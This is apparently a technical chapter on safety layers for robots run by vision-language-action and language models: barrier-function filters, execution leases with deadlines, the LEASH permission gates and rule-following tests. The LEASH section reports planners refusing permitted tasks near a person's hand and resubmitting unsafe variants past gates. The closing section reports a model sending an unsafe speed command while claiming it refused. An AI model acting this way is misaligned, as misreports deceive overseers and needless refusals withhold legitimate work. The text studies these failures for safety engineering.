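| Clear distance | h | Command sent with γ = 2 | Command sent with γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 m | 0.60 m | 0 (unchanged) | 0 (unchanged) |
| 1.35 m | 0.40 m | −0.4 m/s² | 0 (unchanged) |
| 1.15 m | 0.20 m | −0.8 m/s² | 0 (unchanged) |
| 1.00 m | 0.05 m | −1.1 m/s² | −0.7 m/s² |
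| 0.95 m | 0 | −1.2 m/s² | −1.2 m/s² |

A low γ makes the robot slow down early and gently, while a high one lets it keep its speed until it is close. In the calculation, the acceleration changes the moment the filter commands it. The term vτ leaves room for one delayed emergency stop, but a proof for a robot with slow brakes would need to include the delay in the equations of motion.

With several motors, u becomes a list of numbers, and the filter selects the permitted list closest to the proposed one. For many robots, finding that list is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

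### A filter for vision-language-action models

A VLA takes in images, whereas a barrier function needs positions and shapes. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) connects the two with AEGIS, a system that filters the commands of an existing VLA without retraining it. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. AEGIS then fits the smallest ellipsoid around those points and another around the robot's gripper. The barrier function is based on the distance between the two ellipsoids, and a quadratic program adjusts the VLA's command to keep them apart.

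To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues added obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of robot manipulation tests. Each task had two versions, one with an obstacle near the target and one with it across the arm's path. They ran each version 50 times, for 1,600 runs in total. With the arm free to move and rotate, the VLA alone (π0.5) avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs, and AEGIS raised this to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot less often knocked over objects that then hid or blocked its target. The filter's own calculation took 0.356 ms per step, under 2% of the control cycle.

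The paper also proves that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the system has picked the right obstacle and each ellipsoid fully encloses its object. But 31% of the filtered runs still included a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to failures of those assumptions, such as naming the wrong object, misjudging an object's position or discarding too many of its surface points. In others, a part of the arm above the gripper, which the barrier function did not cover, hit something. *VLPSA* and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, both from 2026, address the safety of the rest of the arm.

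### Timid and stuck robots

Critics object that filters make robots overly cautious or leave them stuck. For example, if the warehouse robot's planner keeps commanding it to drive straight on, the filter slows it to a halt about 0.2 m from the trolley and holds it there rather than steering it around.

Some of this timidity comes from judging safety by a single backup manoeuvre. If that backup is braking, the filter restricts the robot whenever braking would fail, even where swerving would work. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) gives the filter a library of fallback manoeuvres. At every step, the filter simulates each one for a few seconds and discards those that break a constraint. It works out which commands would keep each remaining manoeuvre available, then selects the manoeuvre that allows the widest range of commands. It changes the robot's command as little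 as possible to bring it within that range. The robot keeps the selected fallback available but doesn't carry it out. The library also includes the robot's normal behaviour, so a clear path ahead can itself count as evidence of safety.

The hardest test took place in a simulated hospital corridor, with 50 moving people and two or three stretchers that filled its width. The stretchers moved at 3.0 m/s and the robot at no more than 2.85 m/s, so the robot had to enter a side room to avoid them. Over 100 cases, the library filter reached the goal 86% of the time and collided or ran out of permitted commands in 12%. The best single-fallback filter succeeded in 14%. Its only fallback was to retrace the robot's route, so much of the gap reflects its lack of an option to enter a room. In another test, with a drone among moving spheres, one single-fallback filter succeeded in 99% of runs and the library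 filter in 100%.

A variant with the same library, including the side rooms, succeeded in only 1% of the hospital cases. The difference was that it chose the fallback requiring the smallest immediate change to the robot's command. Kim and colleagues suggest that this kept the robot on its route until it had too little time or space to escape. Minimizing interference, the usual aim of a safety filter, can therefore make a robot less safe if the filter does it one moment at a time.

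A filter can also push a learned model into situations that were absent from its training. Hu and colleagues saw arms avoid the obstacle, end up unusually high above the table and then behave erratically. On the longest tasks, with the arm free to rotate, AEGIS lowered the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%, even though it raised the average. One remedy is to have the robot brake but stay on its planned path. This keeps it in states like those it was trained on but doesn't help when the obstacle is on the path.

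*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) changes the training data instead. Most demonstrations for a VLA repeat much the same movement, so the method devotes part of the same demonstration budget to other routes to the goal, such as curved paths or paths to the left and right. A short proof shows that if the new demonstrations visit states closer to those the filter will cause, mixing in any share of them brings the training data closer to those states too. Nobody can check that premise in advance, since the states depend on the filter, the model and the surroundings together. In trials with a real arm and obstacles in its usual path, the method completed the task safely in up to 90% of runs, against 0% for the standard models.

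These replies answer much of the objection where engineers can foresee how a robot can reach safety. They do not cover a robot that has no safe route or whose library lacks the right manoeuvre. When no fallback passes its test, the filter of Kim and colleagues uses the one with the largest predicted margin, without any guarantee.

### What the guarantees assume

A proof that a robot will stay in its safe set applies to the real machine only if the equations in the proof describe how the machine moves. Kim and colleagues tested a case where this match breaks down, simulating a car travelling at 10 m/s towards a patch of black ice with obstacles on it. Full braking was a valid backup on the dry road, but the system had no information about the ice until the car reached it. The filters that relied on braking alone failed in 62% to 78% of 100 trials, while the library filter, which could also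 change lanes, did not fail in any. A heavy load has a similar effect on the warehouse robot. AEGIS uses an even simpler model, in which the gripper reaches the commanded velocity instantly. This is a fair approximation for a slow arm but would be a poor one for a heavy vehicle.

The control loop must also be fast enough at every step. Kim and colleagues report an average of 8 ms per step in the hospital test, but an average does not rule out an occasional step of 200 ms, in which the warehouse robot would travel 24 cm. Guaranteeing this speed requires either an upper limit on the computing time or a mechanism that stops the robot when a result is late.

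Filters can enforce only constraints that engineers can write as functions of the state. Distance to a wall is easy to write this way. "Keep the cup away from the space above the laptop" is possible once the robot has identified both objects, but "do not get in the nurses' way" would be much harder. A barrier function also does not determine whether the site's policy permits an action or whether the planner's proposal makes sense.

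Lastly, the state estimate has to be valid. If an outdated map shows 3 m of free aisle where a trolley stands 0.8 m away, the filter computes h as 2.05 m and lets the robot drive on. Kim and colleagues excluded this problem from their analysis. In their trial with a small wheeled robot among three walking people, motion-capture cameras supplied everyone's position. Their drone flew among virtual obstacles whose positions were already stored in the computer. The trials show that the filter can run in real time on real machines, but not that it would work with a robot's own sensors. The collisions in the AEGIS tests suggest that perception is the weakest of these assumptions for learned robots. Perception sufficiency concerns how good perception must be for a particular action.

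### Completing a task and completing it safely

Collision filters also miss many ways a robot can do harm. It can squeeze too hard, tilt a full cup or sweep a salt shaker off the counter while reaching for something else. Standard tests rarely record such events because they score only whether the robot reached its goal. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures them in two existing sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO and the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365. It leaves the tasks unchanged and scores the recorded movements afterwards.

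The scoring covers eight kinds of violation, including contact force above 200 N, moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm and tilting a held object by more than 15°. A rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle when its task is to put the bottle in a wine rack. Each rule yields a margin that is positive when the robot obeyed and negative when it did not, like the value of a barrier function. The size of the margin distinguishes a contact of 201 N from one of 500 N.

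Fan and colleagues tested 24 models. On LIBERO, fifteen of them completed more than 90% of their tasks, yet between 18% and 28% of their runs broke at least one rule. In the kitchens, between 38% and 56% of each model's successful runs broke at least one. Models that did better at the kitchen tasks were not safer. Among five models tested on the same scenes, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of runs without a violation stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%.

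Some of these violations may come from the tasks themselves. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model broke a rule, so either the task requires firm contact or the rule is too strict. The simulator's contact forces are also approximate, and the limits are not certified safety thresholds. When the researchers changed the limits moderately, the ranking of the models changed little, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs had violations.

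In the recordings, excessive forces typically lasted one to four control steps, at most 200 ms, and the margin hardly shrank beforehand. A monitor that waits for the force reading to approach its limit would usually act too late, so a filter would have to limit the robot's speed before contact. Tilted cups and displaced objects stayed that way for dozens of steps. That leaves time to correct a tilt, but a displaced object may already have fallen to the floor.

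Training can prevent some violations before a filter has to correct them. Fan and colleagues took pairs of successful runs by π0.5, one safe and one unsafe from the same starting position, and trained the model to prefer the safe one. Across three training runs, the average share of safe runs on one LIBERO suite rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. About one run in eleven still broke a rule, so a filter is still needed.

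## The execution lease: permission that expires

A safety filter can keep the warehouse robot from hitting a trolley, but it will let the robot keep driving after the program that ordered the drive has crashed. The filter's equations account for distances and speeds, but not for whether anyone still wants the robot to move. An execution lease adds that condition by giving each permission a deadline.

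### Why a time limit helps

The idea comes from file storage. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a network in which workstations keep local copies of files from a central server. Reading a local copy is fast, but the copy goes out of date when someone changes the original. The server can prevent this by guaranteeing that a file won't change until every workstation with a copy has approved the change.

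The arrangement breaks down when a workstation stops responding. It may have crashed, in which case its copy no longer matters, or it may still be running behind a broken cable and reading the old version. The server can't distinguish the two cases. If it waits for a reply, one crashed workstation can block a change forever, but if it goes ahead, a running workstation may use outdated data. The Andrew file system went ahead, and a workstation that had missed a change could keep using its old copy for up to ten minutes.

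A lease puts a term on the promise, say 10 seconds. The workstation must stop using its copy when the term ends unless it has obtained an extension. If the workstation stops responding, the server can therefore change the file once the 10 seconds are up. A server that crashes and loses its records can recover by waiting out the longest term it had granted before making any changes.

The holder can't use the whole term, because the lease takes time to arrive and the two clocks may disagree. If t_message is the delivery time and ε is an allowance for clock error, the usable term is:

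t_usable = max(0, t_granted − t_message − ε)

If delivery takes 0.1 s and the clock allowance is 0.1 s, a workstation can use a 10 s lease for 9.8 s but cannot use a 0.2 s lease at all. Gray and Cheriton point out that such a short lease is worse than none, because it can still delay changes to the file without letting the workstation use its copy.

Clock errors are dangerous when the workstation's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, because the workstation may then rely on a lease that has already expired by the server's clock. The opposite errors only cause extra messages. The clocks don't have to agree on the time of day, provided that the server sends the term as a duration and engineers know how fast the clocks can drift.

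In a robot, the executor can both grant the permission and enforce it, so a single clock determines when the permission ends. A harness with a slow clock may send commands after the deadline, but the executor will reject them. Expiry is more dangerous in a robot than in file storage, where it leaves an unused copy on a disk. The robot may be travelling at 1.2 m/s when its lease runs out, and the executor then has to bring it to a safe state.

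### What an execution lease specifies

An execution lease has a holder, a scope, a set of conditions and a deadline, along with rules for renewing and revoking it. The executor carries out a command at time t only if the command comes from the holder and falls within the scope, the conditions hold, t is before the deadline, and nobody has revoked the lease. For the drive towards the pallet, these parts might be:

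| Part | Lease for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Holder | The harness process in charge of this trip |
| Scope | Driving the base along this aisle at up to 1.2 m/s, without using the arm |
| Conditions | Laser scanner working, load unchanged, position outside restricted zones |
| Deadline | 1.7 s after the scan that showed 3.0 m of clear aisle |
| Renewal | A new scan and a completed check of the trip |
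| Revocation | By an operator or the site's control system, at any time |

Several familiar devices resemble a lease. One is the watchdog, a timer that triggers a reaction when a component stops checking in. The executor needs a watchdog to enforce a deadline, but a watchdog alone has no scope. It can show that the harness is running, but not that the harness is allowed to drive into a particular aisle.

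Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* is a watchdog timer for Spot, the company's four-legged robot. In one example, Spot records an event after 10 s without a check-in, starts an automatic return after 15 s, cuts motor power after 25 s and switches itself off after 60 s. The timer runs on the robot's own clock.

A hold-to-run switch lets a machine move only while a person keeps pressing it. The operator renews the permission continuously and withdraws it by letting go. This works well for someone guiding a robot arm through a new movement, but a robot that makes 200 trips a day unattended would have no one to press the switch.

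Like an execution lease, an access token, such as one that lets an app read someone's calendar, has a holder, a scope and usually an expiry time. But a lease limits the movement itself, while a server typically checks a token only when a request arrives. A request to drive 12 m could therefore pass one second before the token expires and still run to the end.

An emergency stop has to work for anyone who presses it, whatever permissions are in force. Spot's software stop is separate from its lease for a similar reason. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, designated programs must keep answering a changing challenge from the robot. A wrong answer does not reset the timeout, so a program that repeats an old message can't keep the motors on.

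### From admission to expiry

In *Physical AI*, the executor starts the lease when it admits a task, using its monotonic clock, which only counts forwards. An ordinary clock would be unsafe because a time server could correct it backwards. If that correction were 30 s during a drive, the robot could travel another 36 m on the same permission. In ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, the default clock can even follow simulated time, so *Physical AI* assigns leases and watchdogs to a separate steady clock.

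Every command also has its own expiry. A VLA often sends an action chunk, a short sequence of movements computed from one observation. The lease might have 1.5 s left while the camera image used to compute the chunk remains valid for only another 0.4 s. The executor then has to stop following the chunk after 0.4 s, and it should admit only movements that can finish while both the lease and the command are valid.

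New planner output must not renew the lease, because a planner can keep producing plausible commands from a frozen image. The harness may renew the lease only after completing a full monitoring cycle with valid evidence. If the task monitor stalls, renewal must stop, even if another part of the harness is still sending regular heartbeat signals.

The executor needs a separate rule for late replies. Suppose the wireless link fails for 4 s and then delivers three queued renewals at once. The robot has braked by then, and if the executor accepted the renewals, the robot would start moving again based on checks made seconds earlier. *Physical AI* describes one implementation in which the executor issues a challenge and gives the harness a fixed time to answer it. A late answer cannot start a new term.

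A broken link can also leave two harnesses in charge. An engineer may restart the harness on another computer while the original, now cut off, continues to supervise the same trip. The executor guards against this by checking a sequence number and an "epoch", a number that changes when a new supervisor takes over. When the link recovers, the executor rejects anything from an earlier epoch.

To start the fallback by the deadline, the executor has to allow for the time it takes to detect the expiry and switch over. The fallback also needs its own authority, because otherwise a braking routine would lose permission to brake just when the robot needed to brake.

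After a lease expires, the harness needs fresh information about the robot and a new admission. It may have no record of whether the last action succeeded. If the arm put down a carton just before the link failed, the harness would receive only a timeout, and repeating the order could make the arm fetch a second carton. *Physical AI* therefore calls for the robot to look at both the pickup and drop-off locations before trying again. *RegenHarness* addresses the related problem of repeated messages by giving each request an identity. If the same request arrives twice, the software returns the record of the first attempt instead of starting another movement.

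Another program may be waiting to use the robot when a lease ends. Expiry alone does not stop the wheels, so *RegenHarness* requires a confirmed stop or safe hold before the base passes to a new leaseholder.

The reference software for *RegenHarness* does not yet confirm for every robot that movement has ended before it releases the lease. It releases the lease when its cancel function returns, on the assumption that the function waits for the movement to end. If a robot acknowledges the cancellation before it stops, a second program could start driving the base while it is still moving. Such a robot has to report separately that it has stopped.

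### Spot's lease service

Boston Dynamics' commercial robot Spot already uses some of these rules. According to the company's *Lease Service*, a lease gives its holder ownership of the robot for the purpose of commanding it. A program can lease the whole body or just the arm, gripper or legs, and each part has only one owner at a time. Programs that only read data, such as camera images, don't need a lease.

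Each lease carries a list of numbers that lets the robot recognise old commands. The first number rises with every new lease, and a program that delegates control to another adds a number at the end. A lease numbered [6, 1] is newer than [5, 13] because 6 is greater than 5. If an operator's tablet held lease 5 and a navigation program has since taken over with lease 6, the robot rejects any late command from the tablet.

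On Spot, a lease owner that goes too long without checking in loses its exclusive claim. The lease becomes "stale", and another program may acquire it. If the owner reconnects first, the lease becomes "fresh" again. *Physical AI* is stricter and requires a new admission after any expiry. Spot's rule saves work after a short dropout, but the reconnected program must check for itself whether the surroundings have changed.

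A program can also take a lease by force. Boston Dynamics reserves this for a person who knows what they are taking control from.

Stale ownership would not by itself stop a moving robot, so Spot has other mechanisms to do so. Boston Dynamics' *Source code for bosdyn.client.lease* explains that the robot typically stops and powers off after missed check-ins. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* also advises developers to send short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that the robot stops if their program fails.

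Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* requires every command that directly controls Spot's joints to include an end time on the robot's clock, to prevent "runaway commands". This applies even when developers send new commands hundreds of times a second. Spot therefore handles ownership separately from the expiry of individual commands, much as *Physical AI* recommends.

### How long can a lease last?

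An upper limit follows from what the robot might hit. Suppose a scan shows a clear distance D ahead, the harness fails immediately afterwards, and the robot continues at speed v until its lease runs out. If the lease lasts for a time T after the scan, the robot covers vT before it starts to stop, and then needs its stopping distance d. It stays clear of a stationary obstacle if:

vT + d ≤ D

At 1.2 m/s the warehouse robot's stopping distance is 0.95 m, including its margin. With 3.0 m of clear aisle and nothing moving:

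1.2T + 0.95 ≤ 3.0, so T ≤ 2.05/1.2 ≈ 1.7 s

GPT-6 Astra took 7.7 s per decision in the navigation test described earlier, so a planner of that kind could not renew this lease in time. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s would need 10.2 m of clear aisle to wait for it. A faster part of the harness has to renew the lease.

A person walking towards the robot shortens the term much further. If the person approaches at speed w, they cover wT while the lease runs and a further wt_stop while the robot stops, where t_stop is the time it needs to react and brake. The condition becomes:

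(v + w)T + d + wt_stop ≤ D

The robot takes 0.25 s to react and 0.75 s to brake, or 1.0 s in all. If the person walks at 1.6 m/s:

2.8T + 0.95 + 1.6 ≤ 3.0, so T ≤ 0.45/2.8 ≈ 0.16 s

The same 3.0 m of aisle now supports about a tenth of the original term. Most of the loss comes from the 1.6 m that the person walks while the robot is stopping. Driving more slowly recovers much of it, because the robot stops sooner as well as covering less ground:

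| Speed | Stopping distance | Time to stop | Longest lease, nothing moving | Longest lease, person approaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | 0.95 m | 1.0 s | 1.7 s | 0.16 s |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.75 s | 3.0 s | 0.50 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.56 s | 5.2 s | 0.81 s |

T runs from the time of measurement. Suppose the scan is 0.10 s old when the executor grants the lease. In the still aisle this leaves 1.6 s, but with the person approaching it leaves only 0.06 s, during which the robot covers 7 cm. If the harness started T when the scan arrived, the robot and the person could get another 28 cm closer to each other, which is more than the robot's entire margin.

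*Physical AI* states the rule in terms of data age. For the warehouse robot, the age of the scan plus the possible error in matching the sensor's clock to the executor's must not exceed T. Each command must pass this test both when the executor accepts it and when the motors will carry it out. Fast computing doesn't help if the data wait in a queue. In one of the paper's examples, a model needs 5 ms to compute an action, but its input has already waited 100 ms. With a person approaching, that wait would use up most of the 0.16 s.

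These limits are strict because they assume that only the harness is checking the aisle. A robot with a working scanner and its own safety filter would brake for the person during the lease, so its lease could be longer. The deadline would then depend on how far the site lets the robot drive after the harness has crashed or someone has closed the aisle. This design relies on the filter to prevent the collision, so the filter has to keep working when the harness fails.

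### What has to remain true until the deadline

Small clock errors hardly matter here. If the executor's clock runs 1% slow, a 1.7 s lease lasts 17 ms too long and the robot travels another 2 cm. A frozen executor is much worse, because it can't act on the deadline and the wheels may keep turning at the last commanded speed. *Physical AI* warns that running the lease timer as a separate process on the same computer does not protect against a power loss or an operating system crash. Engineers can apply the same expiry rule one level down, with motor electronics that stop the wheels when the executor stops sending commands, but the brakes and their power supply still have to work.

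The calculation also treats stopping as safe, but whether it is depends on the machine. Boston Dynamics notes that cutting Spot's motor power abruptly makes the robot drop, and recommends letting it sit down first where possible.

The hardest assumption to justify is that nothing invalidates the permission before it expires. A lease limits how long the robot can act on an invalid permission, but it doesn't detect that the permission has become invalid. The still-aisle calculation, for example, does not account for someone stepping out from between two racks just after the scan. To allow for this, the site could treat every opening as if a person were about to walk out of it towards the robot. An opening 2.0 m ahead would then rule out any lease at 1.2 m/s and permit one of about 0.33 s at 0.5 m/s.

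Conditions unrelated to obstacles can also change during a lease. A carton may slide off the platform, or an engineer may install a different motor controller. The executor should check such conditions throughout the lease where it can, and end the permission early if one fails. An operator can also revoke the lease, but the revocation has to reach the robot. If the link is down, the lease still expires at its deadline.

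RLSOK, an open-source authorisation layer for robots, performs a check of this kind, according to its developer in the forum thread *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*. The software issues short-lived permits and, just before sending a command, checks whether the approval or the robot's configuration has changed. In a test, the developer swapped one motion controller for another, and the result changed from "would allow" to "would block". The test used simulated hardware and sent no movement commands, so it showed that the software can detect such a change but not that it can stop a robot.

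### Needless stops and empty renewals

A short lease limits the harm from a crash but makes the robot more sensitive to lost messages. Suppose the harness attempts a renewal every p seconds, each based on a new scan, and a renewal takes δ seconds to go from the scan to the executor. The lease survives k lost renewals in a row if:

(k + 1)p + δ ≤ T

With p = 0.5 s and δ = 0.15 s, the 1.7 s lease survives two consecutive losses and lapses on the third. If the link loses 1% of renewals at random, it will lose three in a row about once every 140 hours of driving. At 0.5 m/s with a person approaching, T is 0.81 s and a single loss stops the robot. At the same loss rate, the robot would stop about 72 times per hour in those conditions. Renewing every 0.2 s would let the lease survive two consecutive losses again.

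Real wireless links tend to lose messages in bursts, for instance when a robot passes behind steel racking, so the true rate could be much higher than calculated here. Frequent stops also create a safety risk, because staff may lengthen the lease until the stops go away without checking whether the robot can still stop in time.

Renewing more often doesn't always work. At 1.2 m/s with a person approaching, the term is 0.16 s and the delay is 0.15 s, which leaves about 0.01 s. The harness would have to renew about a hundred times a second without losing a message. A file lease with too short a term is useless in the same way. The robot should slow down before it gets into this position, or the renewal check should run on board, where the delay is shorter.

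The opposite failure is a lease that never runs out because something renews it automatically. Gray and Cheriton describe a mild form, in which an idle workstation keeps extending leases on files it isn't using. This adds load to the server and interferes with other users. In a robot, automatic renewal can keep permission in force after the program supervising the movement has stopped working.

Spot's programming library makes this easy to do by accident. A background thread checks in every 2 s by default, and it can continue even if the main program hangs. Developers can optionally supply a function that withholds the check-in when their program is in a bad state, and Boston Dynamics gives a frozen user interface as an example. DroneDeploy, whose software can control Spot, likewise says its agent holds the lease as long as the agent is running and no other client takes it.

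This is a reasonable way to manage ownership, where the main concerns are which program is in control and whether it can still be reached. It is too weak for an execution lease, because a running process is no evidence that the aisle is clear or that the trip is still wanted. *Physical AI* proposes a test in which engineers suspend the monitoring loop, leave the heartbeat running, and check that the robot's authority expires on time.

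Requiring real evidence for every renewal will cause more stops, since a single dropped camera image can now delay a renewal. A harness can avoid some of these stops by renewing the lease with tighter limits. For example, if the camera fails but the laser scanner still works, the warehouse robot can't tell a person from a pallet. The harness could still renew the lease at 0.5 m/s, the envelope's speed limit near people, and return to 1.2 m/s once the camera recovers.

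## Leases and permission checks in robots run by language models

A lease limits how long a robot can act on a permission, but the system still needs a way to decide whether to grant it. In 2026, several research groups built permission checks for robots and household devices run by language models, and most measured how often a harmful or unauthorised action got through. Some checks are learned models that process camera images, and others are fixed rules that compare recorded values.

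### Three gates on a robot arm

LEASH, which Zhu and colleagues published in November 2026, places three learned checks between a language model and a robot arm. The task gate checks the user's instruction before planning starts. The action gate checks each movement or skill the planner proposes. The commit gate pauses a longer skill just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something, because a drop or a spill is hard to undo.

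Suppose a user asks a robot to put a cup of water on a coaster, and a laptop lies between the cup and the coaster. The task gate approves the instruction because the goal is harmless. The action gate rejects the straight route over the laptop, so the planner proposes a detour. The commit gate then checks that the cup is above the coaster before the gripper lets go.

Each gate passes the proposal, the current camera images and the last few actions to a decision model, a fast model that returns a score from 0 to 1 instead of text. The proposal goes ahead if the score exceeds 0.5 at the task and action gates, or 0.3 at the commit gate. The commit gate is therefore the most lenient, although it reviews the operations that are hardest to reverse. The planner and the gates share a written policy of 13 rules, such as keeping electrical devices out of liquids.

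Only the task gate can end a task. After a rejection by the action or commit gate, the planner looks at the scene again and proposes something else. A mistaken rejection therefore does little harm, but an unsafe idea gets several chances to be approved. If a gate wrongly approved 5% of unsafe proposals, with independent errors, a planner that kept proposing unsafe variants would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one approved in ten attempts. Under the policy, the planner should not resubmit an unchanged proposal, but some planners do.

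### Harm with and without LEASH

To test LEASH, Zhu and colleagues built RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks for a real robot arm. In some tasks the instruction itself is dangerous, such as putting a phone into a bowl that contains water. In others the goal is harmless but the direct route to it is dangerous, or a hazard appears midway, as when a cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell. The rest include a misleading note in the scene or depend on something the user said earlier, such as mentioning a food allergy.

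The researchers ran each simulated task three times per planner, with and without LEASH, and people judged every run. A run counted as harmful if it caused damage or would probably have done so without intervention, so carrying a drink over a laptop counted even if nothing spilled. Refusing a dangerous instruction counted as a safe success.

| Planner, in simulation | Harmful runs without LEASH | Harmful runs with LEASH | Safe successes without LEASH | Safe successes with LEASH |
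|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0.00% | 78.99% | 80.80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 72.10% | 78.62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 75.00% | 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | 23.19% | 51.09% |

On the real arm, with one run per task, harmful runs fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra (from 2 of 13), GPT-6.1 Sol (from 5), Claude Opus 5.5 (from 3) and Gemini 4 Argon (from 2). With Grok 4.7, they fell from 10 to 5.

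Thirteen runs without harm are weak evidence of a low harm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in 13 independent runs is (1 − p)¹³. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 21%, so the true rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. If LEASH had made no difference and GPT-6 Astra still caused harm in 2 out of 13 runs on average, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing no harm in 13 runs.

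The simulation's 276 runs per planner provide more evidence, but less than 276 independent runs would, because the tasks come from 19 families in which only the objects change, and each task appears three times. If all the runs were independent, GPT-6 Astra's zero would put the upper limit at about 1.1%. If runs within a family always had the same result, there would be only 19 independent results and the limit would be about 15%. The true limit for tasks like these is probably between the two.

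Some of the remaining harm came from poor movement rather than poor judgement. In trials on the real arm, the arm struck the tabletop under both GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, and under Grok 4.7 it also hit the robot's wrist camera. A gate that approves "move to the basket" cannot keep the arm steady on the way, so such a robot also needs the speed limits and safety filters closer to the motors.

Some of the safety also comes from models refusing tasks, which limits a robot's usefulness as a co-worker. With LEASH, the four better planners each safely completed 11 of the 13 physical tasks. None completed the other two, which were to carry a cleaver around a person's hand and to place a knife close to a person's hand. Without LEASH, these planners had declined both tasks without moving the arm. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same planners started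 work at once. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overly cautious around people.

LEASH also made GPT-6 Astra more cautious in some cases where the model had caused no harm. On the simulated tasks that depend on memory, the model succeeded safely in 22 of 45 runs, down from 30.

### The gates and the policy

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gates, because the planners received both the gates and the written policy with LEASH and neither without it. Testing the parts separately would have taken thousands more runs, so Zhu and colleagues examined the logged decisions instead.

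Those logs suggest that the policy prevented much of the harm. With Jev, the default decision model, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals in simulation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the remaining dangerous instructions themselves. When OpenAI's Decisions API replaced Jev, it blocked only 4 of 87 runs with dangerous instructions, but GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in any of them. Without LEASH, it had caused harm in 10 of the 87. The action gate may have prevented some of those 10 cases, but the simplest explanation is that the planner followed the rules in its prompt.

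The action and commit gates got 98% to 100% of their scored decisions right, but the researchers could score only approvals, because a rejected action never ran. If a planner rarely proposes anything harmful, a gate that approved everything would score nearly as well. In a harder test, with GPT-6 Luna as the planner, the action gate approved 25 to 33 unsafe actions, depending on the decision model.

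GPT-6 Luna caused the most harm of the simulated planners, but was also the most accurate reviewer at the task gate. When Luna reviewed GPT-6 Astra's proposals, Astra caused no harm and reached 88.41% safe successes, the highest figure in the simulation. Judging a proposal may be easier than producing a good one, which supports separating the two roles. But Luna took about 12 s per review, compared with 1.5 to 2 s for the faster decision models.

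Running even a sample of the tasks with the policy alone would help show how much the gates add. This matters most for weaker planners, because they are the ones that fail to follow written rules.

### Approval without a deadline

Zhu and colleagues call each approval a lease because it covers only the current task, action or monitored operation. As they describe it, the lease has no deadline. If LEASH used an image of a clear aisle to approve the warehouse robot's ten-second, 12 m drive, the approval would cover the whole drive even if a supervisor closed the aisle after two seconds.

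Under the design in *Physical AI*, that permission would end if it was not renewed by its deadline. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) considers a similar problem with excavators, where an operator may close the dumping site while the machine is swinging a load towards it. Its design adds a monitor that can stop the machine during the movement.

LEASH provides some protection during a long skill, but its commit gate checks only gripper opening and pouring, so it would not detect a hand entering the space under a moving knife until the gripper was about to open. On the simulated tasks where a hazard appears midway, Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in 8 of 45 runs without LEASH and 9 of 45 with it. The other planners caused less harm on these tasks with LEASH. GPT-6 Luna's harmful runs, for example, fell from 35 to 8.

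The gates are too slow to renew a short lease. For the warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s in a still aisle, the longest lease was 1.7 s, counted from the scan. A gate that takes 1.5 s would leave only 0.2 s, and one that takes 2 s would finish after the lease had expired. A learned gate can review the trip before it starts, but a faster check has to renew the lease during the trip.

LEASH nevertheless added little to the total time because the planners were already slow. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the average simulated run lengthened by 1.66%, from 245.21 to 249.28 s. A task can require ten or more gate calls, which alone would add at least 15 s, so other parts of the runs probably took less time. The gates cost about half a US cent per run.

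### How well language models keep rules over long sessions

If much of LEASH's benefit comes from a policy in the planner's prompt, that benefit depends on the planner continuing to follow the policy. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested whether language models keep following such rules over sessions of 100 commands. They gave four models five numerical safety rules for a humanoid robot. The robot had to stop if its camera disconnected or a person came within 0.5 m, and had to stay at or below 30% speed if a person was within 1.0 m. The other rules covered a low battery and the edge of the workspace.

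The main test used text commands and made-up sensor readings, so no robot moved. Some commands pressed the model to ignore a rule. The model received the full conversation each time in half of the sessions, and only the last 20 messages and a summary of the rest in the other half. The safety rules stayed in the prompt in both cases. The table shows violations across five sessions, or 500 commands.

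| Model | Violations with the full history | Violations with a shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| qwen3:8b, run locally | 156 | 51 |

These models are smaller or older than the planners in the LEASH tests, so their violation rates may not apply to those planners. The kinds of error are still informative. With a person 0.6 m away, GPT-4o-mini once sent a command to move at 50% speed while writing in its reply that it had rejected the request. Checking only the reply would have missed the violation, so a harness has to check the command itself.

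Behaviour also changed during a session. Once the battery was low, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes stopped checking the camera and the distance to people, for up to 15 and 12 commands in a row respectively. They correctly refused to move but no longer followed the full procedure. GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept refusing to move for up to eight commands after the camera had reconnected, because it relied on the old status. Shortening the history removed this error but nearly doubled the model's violations.

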